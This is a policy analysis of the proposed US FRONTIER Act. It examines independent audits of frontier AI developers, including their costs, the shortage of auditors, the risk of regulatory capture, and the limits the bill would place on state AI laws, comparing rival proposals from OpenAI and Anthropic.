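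At about the same time, OpenAI set out its position in a blueprint for governing frontier AI. It wanted policymakers to have continuous information about the most sensitive work, including powerful models that companies use only internally and progress towards AI that improves itself. According to Fathom, however, the government would have only an advisory role in releases under the blueprint, and CAISI would set the method for audits but not the level of safety a model had to reach. An auditor could then follow the official method and still have no official standard for whether the model was safe enough.

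By October Anthropic's position looked weaker. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaked copy of a draft bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. But to block a model, the department would have to convince a court that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

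Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would override some state laws, including SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would change the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. Anthropic has good reason to want the government to ask a judge first, because this protects developers from arbitrary decisions. But in June Anthropic called for a power to block unsafe models, and it should explain why the power it proposed in October was so narrow.

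These drafts could matter more than the FRONTIER Act's place in the queue. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and bills from the old one expire. If the Act hasn't passed by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, and its rivals will start from the same point.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). The roundup also reports an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But Senate Democrats are short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill. In September President Trump still opposed regulation, according to *AI threats confront a Congress far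 from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026), and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A compulsory audit law would therefore need Republican votes, which is one reason to take a bill with sponsors from both parties seriously.

### Would audits cost too much?

Very large developers can afford an auditor. They spend at least $10 billion over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the deepest audits would cost several million dollars a year. Five million dollars would be 0.15% of the smallest qualifying budget. Even an arrangement as expensive as the one between Anthropic and Accenture, at $200 million a year, would take 6%.

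Delay could cost more. If a new model would bring in $20 million a day, a three-week wait would cost $420 million. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't make a developer wait for an IVO before releasing a model, which would avoid most of this cost but also remove some of the protection. Lawmakers who wanted to require approval before each release would have to justify the delay.

Fixed costs can also help large companies by driving out small ones. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors, and the market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated. Websites tended to keep the big vendors, such as Google.

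That law applied to companies of every size, but the FRONTIER Act exempts most of the industry. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin defending the spending thresholds as a way to keep start-ups out of "unnecessary federal red tape". The defence is fair. A company that has just become "large" spends about $333 million a year, so a $1 million compliance audit would take 0.3% of its budget. The bill is more likely to favour large companies in the market for auditors, where a small research group might struggle to meet all the licensing requirements. It partly addresses this by letting an IVO subcontract specialised work, provided the subcontractor follows the same conflict-of-interest rules.

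### Are there enough auditors?

To allow for the shortage of auditors, the bill requires very large developers to retain an IVO only within a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one with room for a client. But the department has no deadline for granting that licence, so the requirement could be delayed indefinitely.

If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the regulations would be due in late December and compliance audits would begin by July 2028. If the department licensed the first IVO in March 2028, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until September 2029. Under the accord, six companies promised to hire their auditors by the end of 2026.

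Read literally, the bill would start the compliance period for every very large developer as soon as one IVO had room for one client. If no other IVO had a licence a year later, the remaining developers would be breaking the law through no fault of their own, and the only IVO could charge almost anything. It would make more sense to start each developer's compliance period when an IVO was available to it. Until then, a public institute could do the assessment.

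A shortage also makes strict conflict-of-interest rules harder to enforce, because officials might license a compromised IVO if they had no better candidate. The bill requires the government's own auditor to report to Congress each year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are, which would at least make the problem visible.

### Could the companies capture the regulator?

Requiring an outside certifier does little good if the developer can influence the office that licenses certifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, though every other Under Secretary in the department needs one. The Secretary would also make the final decision on emergency orders. The department promotes American AI companies, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, has promised an inquiry into its dealings with the chipmaker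 Nvidia.

The bill has one good protection against capture. State attorneys general can choose to receive the IVOs' reports and can sue a developer that breaks the rules. They include members of both parties and don't answer to the president, so a developer favored by the administration could still face a state lawsuit. However, states can't suspend a model, and if the federal attorney general sues first, a state can't bring its own case on the same violations until the federal one ends. A friendly administration could therefore delay state lawsuits by filing a weak case and prolonging it.

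Capture is a danger for any regulator, which is a reason to give the licensing office a fixed term and its own budget. The danger doesn't by itself justify leaving certification with the developer, who would then control the certifier from the start.

### What the states would lose

State powers have been the most divisive part of every federal proposal. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours federal rules. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed the limits on state law in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

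The sponsors narrowed those limits. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws, but they could not place new audit, transparency or incident-reporting obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risks. Blocking these state obligations has a benefit, because a developer facing 50 different sets of audit rules could spend more on paperwork than on safety, and the few qualified auditors would have to repeat the same work in different formats.

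The narrower version still creates three problems. First, it is unclear whether the clause would affect existing laws. King describes it as affecting new state rules, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says it is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law. A court might have to decide whether those laws remain in force.

The limits on states would also take effect too early. The bill gives them no separate starting date, so they would apply from enactment. The federal duty to have a compliance audit would begin a year later, and the duty to retain an IVO later still. If the clause overrides SB 53, Californians could lose some existing protection long before the first IVO report.

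Finally, the clause covers every AI developer, including those too small to require a federal audit. A research company that had spent $20 billion and earned nothing would need no auditor under federal law, and no state could require it to have its catastrophic risks audited. Congress could solve most of these problems by applying the clause only to developers that federal law requires to be audited, and only after an IVO has assessed them.
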